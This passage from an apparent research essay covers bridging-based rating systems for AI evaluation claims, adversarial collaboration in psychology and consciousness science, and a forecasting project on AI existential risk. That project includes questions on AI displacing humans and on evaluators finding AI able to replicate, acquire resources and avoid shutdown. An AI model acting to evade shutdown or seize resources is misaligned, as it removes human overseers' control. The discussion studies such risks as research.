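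The parties also differ more on some parts of the argument than others. Labow reports that similar shares of both want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, but that they diverge on competition with other countries. In a Politico poll quoted in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026), 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they split over whether to slow down if that meant falling behind. Donald Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development. A bridging system would easily find statements about AI that both parties like, such as "Humans should stay in control", but agreement on such a statement would not settle any dispute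 about a test result.

If AI does become a party issue, X's left–right axis will describe the disagreement better, and statements about AI will be less likely to win support from both sides. The topics that divide left and right most sharply have some of the lowest publication rates in the table.

### What divides people better than party

Trust and attitudes to technology have been better guides to people's views on AI than party. For *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024. Attitudes to AI were associated with trust in science, experience of tools such as ChatGPT, gender, and whether people preferred caution or unrestricted innovation. The researchers also examined party identification but do not list it among the main factors. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports that trust and perceived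 risk were moderate to strong predictors of support for slowing AI down or banning some kinds of it.

The second axis in Community Notes may still fit AI poorly, because people trust some institutions more than others. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* treats trust in government, in industry and in AI itself as separate attitudes, and a person can believe a health agency about vaccines but disbelieve an AI company about its own model. Partisan differences in trust can also change over time. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports such a change in confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. The Washington Times (2026) describes a poll in which the parties' opinions of AI companies were about equal in 2024 and have since moved far apart. A rater's position learned from COVID notes could therefore be a poor guide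 to how that person will respond to an AI company's safety report.

People probably also divide over how fast AI will improve, because expectations of progress affect both the causal claims and the forecasts on which the podcast guests mostly disagreed. Someone who thinks chatbots will soon overcome their current failings will interpret the Active Site trial quite differently from someone who thinks chatbots have nearly peaked.

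The split between researchers who study catastrophe and those who study present harms may barely exist among the public. In Travis M.'s survey, people who worried about one harm tended to worry about all the others, from deepfakes to superintelligence, and a single general level of concern accounted for about half of the variation in answers. A bridging model trained on the public's ratings of AI statements might place people on a scale from unworried to worried, with both groups of researchers at the worried end.

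### Where ethics and safety researchers agree

Those two groups do have separate literatures. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half on AI safety. They had a language model score how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns, then checked 272 of the scores by hand. They found no substantial engagement in 95.4% of the papers. Of the other 163, 32 were hostile. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing outright, for example by arguing that fear of losing control of AI assumes abilities that deployed systems often lack.

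A second language model sorted the contents of those 163 papers into themes. The most common theme, "safety claims must earn evidential authority", appeared in 53 of the 71 ethics papers (75%) and 70 of the 92 safety papers (76%). Ethics writers complained that many benchmarks never define what they measure. Safety writers worried that a probe meant to detect whether a model believes a sentence might only be detecting the word "not". Both doubts concern construct validity, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the largest opportunity for the two fields to work together is a joint account of what evaluations can establish.

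The percentages cover only the few papers that already discussed the other side, so they do not show that three quarters of either field holds this view. Nobody independently checked the second model's sorting, either. The overlap is still useful, because raters from both fields could probably agree on a note pointing out that a biology test had no human baseline. Such a note would help with the first two steps of the pathogen claim, the score and the skill.

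Researchers who agree that a test is flawed may still disagree about what the flaw implies. A safety researcher may think that the test fails to show that a dangerous model is safe, while an ethics researcher may think that it fails to show that an exaggerated threat is real. A system that rewarded their agreement would tend to publish criticism of every evaluation, whatever its result, and very little about what any evaluation had established.

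### The pathogen claim on two axes

Suppose 20 people rate statements about whether chatbots help novices make a pathogen. Sixteen trust the institutions that publish test results and four do not. Half of each group expects rapid AI progress and the other half expects slow progress. As in the earlier example, there are no penalties, ratings can take any value from 0 to 1, and zero on the axis is halfway between the camps. Most of the statements are about future models, so the main divide found by a one-axis fit is expected progress.

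| Statement | Ratings | One-axis score | Two-axis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's test shows its model outscoring virologists | 0.9 from people who trust institutions, 0.1 from the rest | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Newer chatbots would have helped the novices in the trial | 0.9 from people who expect rapid progress, 0.1 from the rest | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Too few novices finished the trial to rule out a moderate effect | 0.7 from everyone | 0.70 | 0.70 |
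| The evidence about novices is mixed | 0.5 from everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The one-axis fit ranks the statement about the company's test first, although everyone who distrusts institutions rejects it. Each end of the progress axis has eight people who trust institutions and two who do not, so the average rating is 0.74 at both ends. The model therefore fits a flat line and treats the statement as bridging the divide. A limit on the viewpoint factor would not exclude the statement, because its factor is zero. The two-axis fit gives each camp on the trust axis equal weight, so the statement's score drops to 0.50 and the statement about the size of the trial ranks first.

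Bridging generally protects minorities only on the divides that the model represents. On any other divide, it works like an ordinary average, so the larger side wins.

With ten people on each side of the trust divide, the statement about the company's test would score 0.50 on the one-axis fit, the same as "the evidence about novices is mixed". The one-axis fit does not distinguish the first statement, which half the raters support enthusiastically, from the second, which leaves everyone lukewarm. The two-axis fit also gives both the same score, but it records that the first splits people on trust. The unpublished notes in *Two Fault Lines* are in the same position.

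Community Notes would probably miss both divides in this example. It derives its axis from ratings on every subject, and people's expectations about AI can have little to do with how they rate notes on immigration. A system for AI evaluations would need to learn its axes from ratings of statements about AI.

### Specialists or a general crowd

It would also need raters who understand the statements. Suppose two camps of ordinary users each approve 60% of true statements about a virology benchmark and 50% of false ones. If their mistakes are independent, approval by both multiplies the odds that a statement is true by only 1.44. Two camps of specialists with the approval rates used earlier, 80% for true statements and 30% for false ones, would multiply the odds by about 7, or by 2.7 if they made exactly the same mistakes. It would take six independent camps of ordinary users to exceed the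 lower figure. These rates are invented, but they suggest that for technical claims, some competence among raters improves accuracy more than a lot of diversity does.

Specialists are scarce, though, and bridging works less well with few raters. Andreou and Sirivianos found only 1,921 notes in Greek, with a median of 19 ratings each, compared with 37 for all notes. X had published 7.76% of the Greek notes. After adjustment for the number of ratings, that rate rose to 11.68%, slightly above the overall rate, so the shortage of raters, not the rule itself, put Greek notes at a disadvantage.

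A panel can get around part of this by asking every member to rate every statement. If 60 specialists each rated 40 statements, they would produce 2,400 ratings from which to estimate the 301 numbers in a two-axis model. Nobody could dominate by rating more than the others, whereas on X the busiest tenth of raters supply 61.5% of the ratings. The organisers could also ask members directly about their trust in AI companies and their forecasts of progress, instead of inferring the axes from ratings.

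The organisers could sort members into four groups of 15 by their answers and score each statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. Groups of 15 would give only rough estimates. A statement that 70% of such specialists would approve of could easily get anything from 47% to 93% in one group. The lowest of four such figures would average about 58%, so the panel would reject some statements that deserved to pass. Four groups of 60 would halve the error, but it might be hard to find 240 people who know enough about both virology and AI evaluations. Lowering the approval threshold to compensate would be risky. Andreou and Sirivianos warn against doing so for small language communities, because a few people can coordinate their ratings most easily in a close-knit group.

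Specialists also tend to know each other. They share employers and funders, and they may recognise a colleague's unsigned argument. If the errors of 15 raters have a correlation of 0.2, their ratings carry about as much information as those of four independent people. Hiding authors' names and everyone's ratings until the vote closes would reduce direct influence, but not the effects of a shared education. Recruiting from several countries and from outside AI companies would probably help more.

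Someone also has to write the statements, and most people write for their own side. On X, 71.2% of notes lean the same way politically as their author, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Only 9.4% of raters with strong political leanings regularly write notes near the political centre. A panel could ask each member for a statement they believe and expect the other groups to accept, which X does not ask of its volunteers.

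A specialist panel is the better choice for the score and skill steps of the pathogen claim, since a general crowd's approval would be weak evidence about the benchmark. A general crowd is more useful for testing whether ordinary readers find the panel's wording slanted. But a small panel gives up one of bridging's main advantages, which is that nobody has to specify the camps. The panel's organisers must decide which disagreements matter before they invite anyone, and the scoring rule will not protect a camp they overlook.

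## How adversarial collaboration works, and its record in other sciences

Adversarial collaboration lets opponents design and run a better test together, which a panel that only rates statements about a test cannot do. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman named the method and wanted it to replace the usual exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, he complained that critics in such exchanges tend to caricature a position, refute the weakest argument in the caricature and declare victory.

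The best-known early example is *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), which also set out a protocol for others to follow. It presented the method as new, but an *Erratum* (2001) credits Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke with doing much the same in 1988.

### The procedure

Kahneman became interested in adversarial collaboration after he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, failed to settle a disagreement about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment, get her to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory, and then obtain that result. Within minutes she would find a plausible reason why it fitted her theory. When she designed a test of his view, he did the same.

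Kahneman's explanation was that people normally reason forward, from a theory to its implications. Before a good test is run, a theorist could escape it only by thinking of an extra assumption that is hard to find. Once the result is known, working backwards to an assumption that reconciles the theory with it is much easier.

If one theory gives a result a 90% probability and its rival gives it 20%, observing that result multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 4.5. If the rival's defender then adds an assumption under which the result had an 80% probability, the ratio drops to about 1.1 and the experiment seems to have shown almost nothing. A prediction written before the experiment keeps the 20% on record. The revised theory may be correct, but it needs a new test.

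Each side starts by describing the other's position, revising the description until the other side accepts it. The Adversarial Collaboration Project, which Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock run at the University of Pennsylvania, asks for this so that nobody has to defend a caricature. The two sides may also discover that they have been using one word for different things.

The rivals then look for a test that both consider fair and whose outcome they predict differently. The test can be an experiment or, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk, a set of forecasting questions. Designing it jointly stops either side from choosing a method that favours its own theory. Clark, Costello and colleagues (2022) argue in *Keep your enemies close* that open-science rules cannot do this alone, because a researcher can follow them all and still pick a definition that protects a favoured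 theory.

Before collecting data, the participants write down which results would change their minds, at least somewhat, and how they would interpret unexpected results. Under the 2001 protocol, they give these notes to a neutral arbiter so that nobody can later misremember a prediction. They also assume from the start that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more, which lets the losing side test any new explanation it thinks of.

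The arbiter also collects and controls the data, and may publish with only one side if the other refuses to cooperate, so a disappointed participant can't bury the result. Finally, everyone signs a joint article that reports the findings and whatever the sides agree on, followed by separate short comments. The participants can disagree about what the findings mean without delaying publication, and a length limit on the comments keeps the argument from dragging on. Kahneman told Big Think that participants have to be willing to accept a draw.

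### The bank teller experiments

The 2001 study concerned a famous error in reasoning. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people judge Linda more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, although everyone in the first group is also in the second. Kahneman and Amos Tversky thought people were judging by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group.

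Ralph Hertwig suspected that the wording caused the error. "Bank tellers and active feminists" might seem to include feminists who do not work in banks, just as "we invited friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other. Hertwig proposed the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" and predicted that the error would disappear. Kahneman accepted the phrase but predicted that the error would remain.

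Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, asked separate groups of students how many of 100 people like Linda fitted each description. If a group gave a higher average for the combined description than another group gave for bank tellers alone, that counted as the error.

| Experiment | "Bank tellers" | Combined with "and" | Combined with "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one unrelated occupation to judge as well | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
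| 2: nothing else to judge | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3: five other categories, ranked first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The first experiment supported Kahneman. Hertwig then proposed removing the unrelated occupation, and the error disappeared with the wording "and are". Kahneman said this result was a complete surprise. For the third experiment, he proposed giving people several categories to compare, and the error came back. Each researcher was right under the conditions he chose, but nobody had foreseen how much those conditions mattered.

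Hertwig conceded that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the error. Kahneman conceded that people sometimes override judgements of resemblance, and suggested that they think more analytically when they have only one item to judge. He admitted that this explanation came after the fact and proposed experiments that could refute it. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, a 2021 replication by Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, found the error again for Linda and no support for Hertwig's account. It did not find the error for James, the other character in the original study. FORRT, a database of replications, records the outcome as mixed.

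### Two theories of consciousness

A much larger collaboration, the Cogitate consortium, tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when a network that relies heavily on the front of the brain broadcasts information about it across the brain. In integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself as a unified whole. Supporters of this theory expect to find that network mainly towards the back of the brain.

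*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. Neutral teams recorded their brain activity with two kinds of scanner or, in epilepsy patients, with implanted electrodes. Supporters of both theories helped set the predictions and the pass/fail criteria but did not collect or analyse the data.

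| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person is seeing? | At the back, with nothing gained by adding the front: confirmed | At the front too: confirmed for the type of image, mostly not for its orientation |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the image, at the back: passed, though not for orientation | A burst at the front when the image appears and another when it disappears: only the first found |
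| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts: not found | The front and specialised visual areas, briefly: not found on the agreed measure, found on an exploratory one |

The missing second burst is strong evidence against the workspace prediction. Poor sensitivity is an unlikely explanation, because the same methods detected such bursts elsewhere in the brain and a clear response at the front of the brain when the image appeared. The missing synchrony is somewhat weaker evidence against integrated information theory, because few of the implanted electrodes were in the early visual areas where the theory's supporters expected it.

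Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and published each side's interpretation separately. They had also acknowledged that their design tested only where and when each theory predicts activity in the brain, because the theories' mathematical or computational core is hard to test. A supporter could therefore change the predicted location and keep the core.

The dispute began before the paper appeared. The New York Times (2025) reports that Hakwan Lau, who has developed his own theory, reviewed the paper for *Nature* in 2023 and thought the consortium had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. Lau then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that called integrated information theory pseudoscience and said the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims. The critics later argued in *What makes a theory of consciousness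 unscientific?* (2025) that nobody could test those claims even in principle. Giulio Tononi, who developed integrated information theory, and his colleagues replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact".

The consortium had persuaded two rival camps to accept common rules for the test, but the rest of the field, including these critics, had never agreed to them. One critic, Joel Snyder, objected that other theories could have made the same predictions. The two camps had little reason to worry about this when they were looking for differences between their own theories.

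Kahneman had predicted that the theorists in such projects would go back on their commitment to take unwelcome results seriously. Lau said in 2025 that the results did not seem to have affected the theories. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test both theories again in monkeys and mice. Tononi is a co-author. The new tests could be a way of avoiding defeat, but they are also a reasonable response to a gap in the first study, which did not record from single neurons.

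### Political ideology and rigid belief

Psychologists have long disputed whether conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than liberals, whether the two are equally rigid, or whether rigidity is greatest at both extremes. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers who had published in support of each view. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and discarded those that any member of the team considered flawed or biased. The only measure left was how far people change a belief when they see evidence.

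The team then tested possible statements on 2,012 people to find pairs that favoured opposite sides. In one pair, the first statement was that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents, and the second was that state economies do better under Republican governors. Across two preregistered studies, 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of such statements from 0 to 100, read supporting evidence, and rated them again.

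People who were one standard deviation more conservative than average moved 0.6 to 1.0 points less towards the evidence, on a scale of change from −100 to 100. People who were one standard deviation more extreme moved 1.0 to 1.5 points less. Conservatism measured by ratings of specific political issues had no clear relationship with rigidity.

The whole team accepted these numbers but did not agree on how to interpret them. They had chosen not to set a smallest effect that would matter, because they thought any cut-off would be arbitrary and found no suitable benchmark in earlier work. Bowes and colleagues expect people who think conservatives are more rigid to point out that the effect was in the predicted direction in both studies, and people who think the two sides are equal to point out that it was close to zero. If the team had agreed to count anything under two points as no difference,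 the result would have supported the view that the two sides are equal.

The study still makes it hard to claim that ideology has a large effect on this kind of belief change. It is weaker evidence about rigidity in general, since Bowes and colleagues acknowledge that some other measures would almost certainly give different results. Agreeing on one measure made the test fair, but anyone who prefers one of the other 43 can still dispute the result.

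### An experiment that AI helped to design

*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) reports a collaboration on how people judge a display of faces. Viewers tend to overestimate the share of faces that belong to an ethnic minority. The dispute was about whether they overestimate it more when that group is also a minority in the viewers' own community.

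Large language models extracted and organised the competing claims, helped identify the main disagreements and drafted experiments that might settle them. Researchers revised the drafts and ran two preregistered experiments that varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the viewers' communities. People overestimated a group's share of the faces more when it was a minority both among the faces and in their community. After the two camps saw the results, their levels of confidence in the key hypotheses moved closer together.

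The researchers did not compare this project with one that people had organised without AI, so how much the AI contributed is unknown. The question was also unusually well suited to an experiment, which may explain the convergence just as well. The researchers suggest that a language model can make collaborations easier to start and the process seem fairer. A model could still misstate one side's claim, so the rivals need to check its summaries.

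### Narrow predictions and broad theories

In this record, joint tests seem to decide narrow predictions, while broad theories survive by revising what they predict. The consciousness study fits this pattern best. It contradicted specific claims about timing and synchrony, and both theories are still in use. The bank teller experiments fit reasonably well, since Kahneman kept the theory about resemblance by adding an assumption about when people think analytically. But he also accepted a new limit on the theory, which is a more useful revision than one that only explains away a failure.

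The ideology study is a counterexample because its narrow prediction remained undecided despite precise data. Nobody had said what would count as defeat, so nobody needed to revise a theory to avoid it. The study of faces is a different kind of counterexample because the camps did change their minds. But they disagreed only about a single effect, so the study does not show that supporters of a broad theory would do the same.

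*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports a similar mixture from a survey of 29 people who had worked on 13 projects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Nobody said that the results favoured the other side, and five people complained that their opponents had not changed their minds enough. Isch and colleagues know of no collaboration in which one side openly admitted complete defeat. But one participant conceded a narrow point, saying they had discovered that their own team's choice of analysis was partly responsible for the original conflict.

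The survey probably makes the method look better than it is. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Researchers who suspect their theory is weak may also avoid taking part, so the collaborations that happen may be the ones least likely to produce a clear loser.

### The case for joint tests when nobody concedes

Kahneman thought the method was worthwhile even if the participants never changed their minds, because observers could change theirs. Over time, they can see whether a theorist is improving a theory or only protecting it. His example was research on behavioural priming, such as the claim that thinking about old age makes people walk more slowly. When other laboratories failed to reproduce such findings, the researchers behind them did not concede, but students learned not to stake their careers on the subject. Those were ordinary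 replications, so the example supports his point about observers more than it supports adversarial collaboration. The neuroscientist Anil Seth made a similar point about the consciousness study, whose audience is much larger than the group that designed it.

Joint design may also produce better evidence. Kahneman believed that researchers favour their own theories without noticing, because their intuition leads them to experiments that are likely to work. An opponent pushes for the experiments most likely to contradict those theories. Ceci and colleagues, quoted by the philosopher Mayo, argue that this motive to test the other side severely should give people more confidence in the conclusions.

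Most of the participants Isch and colleagues surveyed thought their joint project was better than their other work, and none thought it was worse. This is weak evidence, because they were judging their own papers. Bowes and colleagues suggest a better check, comparing the effects found in joint studies with those the same researchers had reported separately. Smaller effects in the joint studies would suggest that opponents stop each other from choosing methods that favor their own views.

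Researchers in a second consciousness collaboration, called INTREPID, warn in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* that searching for experiments on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to tests of peripheral claims. A theory may need extra assumptions to make any prediction, and its supporters then have little confidence in the result they predict. Ferrante and colleagues had weighted their own predictions by judgement and then called for a formal way of combining evidence. INTREPID plans to compare the theories with a Bayesian analysis of all their registered predictions, according to *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*.

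Adversarial collaborations can also be slow and expensive. The Cogitate team began planning in 2018 and published in 2025. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* points out that at this pace, a field with more than two dozen theories cannot test them all a few at a time. The bank teller experiments needed only questionnaires and a few hundred students each, so the time and money required depend largely on the subject.

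More money would not help with some disagreements. Heterodox Academy's *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship* recommends the method for empirical questions that a result could answer, and says it is likely to help less when people disagree about values or about what counts as valid evidence. Even then, it may be worth trying if the rivals can agree on a test of a factual claim within the dispute.

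## Adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried adversarial collaboration on whether AI will destroy humanity this century, one of the largest disagreements about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about catastrophe spent eight weeks looking for evidence that would change each other's minds. The two groups finished almost as far apart as they had started, but they recorded in detail what each would count as evidence. A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

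### Eight weeks of discussion

The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. In a forecasting tournament the year before, all of them had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

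The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. On the calls they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all due to resolve by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. For every question they estimated how likely a "yes" was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if the answer was "yes". The median sceptic put in 80 hours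 and the median concerned participant 31.

| Group | Median risk at the start | Median risk at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Outside events contributed to even this small convergence. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public were starting to react. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three gave policy responses to AI as the reason. One sceptic doubled their forecast simply because most other people's were higher. Without a comparison group that followed the same news but skipped the discussions, nobody can say how much the discussions contributed.

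Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The groups might have failed to understand each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or had different worldviews.

### Whether the groups understood each other

Some readers of the earlier tournament had suspected that superforecasters rated the risk low because they had never taken in the arguments for it. At the end of the 2023 project, the organisers asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists mostly matched. For example, both groups listed the difficulty of making AI systems do what their developers intend as a reason for concern, and both wrote on the other side that killing every human is hard and that the case for AI risk is largely theoretical.

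The sceptics' version of the concerned group's case had one notable gap, which a reader pointed out beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. It left out the first claim on the concerned group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics argued the reverse, that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out.

The choice between these framings can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose five independent events each have a 50% chance of happening. The probability of a catastrophe is about 3% if all five must happen to cause it, and about 97% if all five must happen to avoid it. A participant assigned the alias Teshi described this difference to the others during the project, so at least some sceptics had heard it.

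Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement, and the survey supports this conclusion. They acknowledge that people may be able to summarise an argument without fully understanding it. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and some people on both sides thought their opponents had missed the point.

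### The next thousand years

The groups were much closer on what AI will eventually be able to do. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. When asked for the year in which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

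Sceptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, and that AI's physical abilities would lag behind its cognitive ones. They put the chance that people would build powerful AI but not deploy it widely at about 20%, while the concerned group put it at 4%.

At one participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes: AI causing extinction, halving the population, or pushing the typical person's well-being below 4 out of 10.

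| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not add up to 100%. Over the whole period, the two groups gave these outcomes a 40% and a 30% chance, respectively. Rosenberg and colleagues treat this as substantial evidence that the groups disagree less when forecasts cover longer periods and a wider range of harms.

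The agreement is narrower than it looks, because the question combines extinction with outcomes that people could recover from. On whether AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, the medians were 12% and 0.02%. Rosenberg and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no evidence anyone can forecast centuries ahead, so the similar totals are weak evidence about the actual risk. The survey did show that many sceptics expect serious trouble from AI, but later and in milder forms.

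This could still help with decisions. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Someone with that view could support strict safeguards without accepting the higher estimate.

### Different worldviews, or different burdens of proof

Rosenberg and colleagues also observed that the concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics relied on how slowly the world usually changes. The researchers suggest that the groups' worldviews differ in ways that go beyond AI.

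Readers of the summary on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned this. One pointed out that the difference is general only if the concerned group reasons this way about other subjects too. Otherwise it could be special pleading for an idea they are attached to. Another thought the difference came from the positions themselves. Someone who expects the future to resemble the past can point to the record, but someone who predicts a break with it has to explain why, probably in several steps. A third accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, however good the reason for making them.

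The project's results cannot distinguish between these accounts, because it covered only AI. Rosenberg and colleagues propose running a similar exercise on other disputed topics. If the same people trusted long theoretical arguments about economic policy, for example, the worldview explanation would be much more plausible.

### Measuring how much an answer would matter

The remaining possibility, and the most relevant one for AI evaluations, is that the groups expected different things by 2030. To test it, Rosenberg and colleagues measured how much each answer would change people's minds, using one measure for individuals and another for pairs of opponents.

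The value of information is the amount a person expects to learn about the main question from the answer to a possible crux, C. It is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probabilities:

KL(a, b) = a × log(a / b) + (1 − a) × log[(1 − a) / (1 − b)]

This is the expected improvement in a forecaster's score from replacing forecast b with forecast a, if a is right. The logarithms are in base 10. The value of information weights the improvement from each answer by how likely that answer is:

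value of information = P(C) × KL(risk if C, risk now) + P(not C) × KL(risk if not C, risk now)

In one example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a concerned participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and the chance that a crux occurs at 20%. The participant would lower that risk estimate to 6.2% if the crux occurred and raise it to 29.7% if it did not. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. If a person's current estimate differs from the probability-weighted average of the estimates they expect to hold later, they should change it now.

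The two divergences are about 0.054 and 0.0025, so the crux's value of information is 0.2 × 0.054 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.013. More than four fifths of that comes from the less likely outcome. Learning for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.244 to this person, so the crux is worth about 5% as much.

The averaging rule also explains why a sceptic at 0.1% cannot expect large updates. If a "yes" would raise this person's estimate to 1%, they can give "yes" a probability of at most 10%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. If a "yes" would raise it to 20%, the limit is 0.5%. These limits apply to anyone who starts at 0.1%, however open-minded. Even the oracle would be worth only 0.0034 to them, about a seventieth of its value to someone at 25%.

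Rosenberg and colleagues therefore compare questions by their share of the oracle's value. The median sceptic's best question captured 9.5% of that value, compared with 5.3% for the median concerned participant. By this measure, the sceptics expected to learn at least as much as the concerned participants did.

### What would change each group's mind

The table shows each group's median answers to some of the questions. The risk figures are the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 after a "yes" and after a "no".

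| Question for 2030 | Concerned: chance of "yes" | Concerned: risk after "yes" / "no" | Sceptics: chance of "yes" | Sceptics: risk after "yes" / "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk? | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Do superforecasters put the risk at 5% or more? | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Have major powers been at war for a year? | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
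| Has METR or a similar group found that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Has US economic growth averaged 4% or more? | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants took such a change as a sign of new evidence, rather than just planning to defer to their peers. This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't help much with designing a test because it doesn't specify the evidence. The concerned group would also learn something if superforecasters changed their minds, whereas the median sceptic would learn nothing from a change among alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend.

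Many popular topics were poor cruxes. Faster growth in the United States would not have changed the median person's view in either group. The organisers also asked about world economic growth above 15% in a single year by 2070, which the concerned group gave a 43% chance and the sceptics 2%. Ten of the 22 thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took it as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was close. An easily measured event can still be useless for settling a dispute if people interpret it in opposite ways.

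Some of these answers are unreliable. The organisers asked twice about AI causing two large, escalating disasters by 2030. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said such disasters would raise the risk of catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour's thought, the median fell to 17%, below their starting estimate. Concerned participants also expected new AI policies to affect their estimates only slightly, but several later lowered those estimates because of the policy response to GPT-4. Each group had only 11 people, so much of the ranking of questions could also be due to chance.

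### The best shared crux

To find out which answers would bring opponents closer together, Rosenberg and colleagues used the value of discrimination. They measured the disagreement between two people by adding the divergence in both directions:

disagreement(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

The value of discrimination is the expected fall in this number once the answer is known:

value of discrimination = disagreement now − [g × disagreement if C + (1 − g) × disagreement if not C]

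Here g is a compromise between the two people's estimates of how likely C is. It is the square root of the product of their odds, converted back into a probability. A positive value means they expect to disagree less, and a negative value means they expect to disagree more.

The question about METR was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. No other question was the best for more than seven pairs. The median pair on the METR question was Yael, who was concerned, and Blake, a sceptic.

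| | Yael's risk | Blake's risk | Gap in percentage points | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If METR finds the abilities | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If it does not | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

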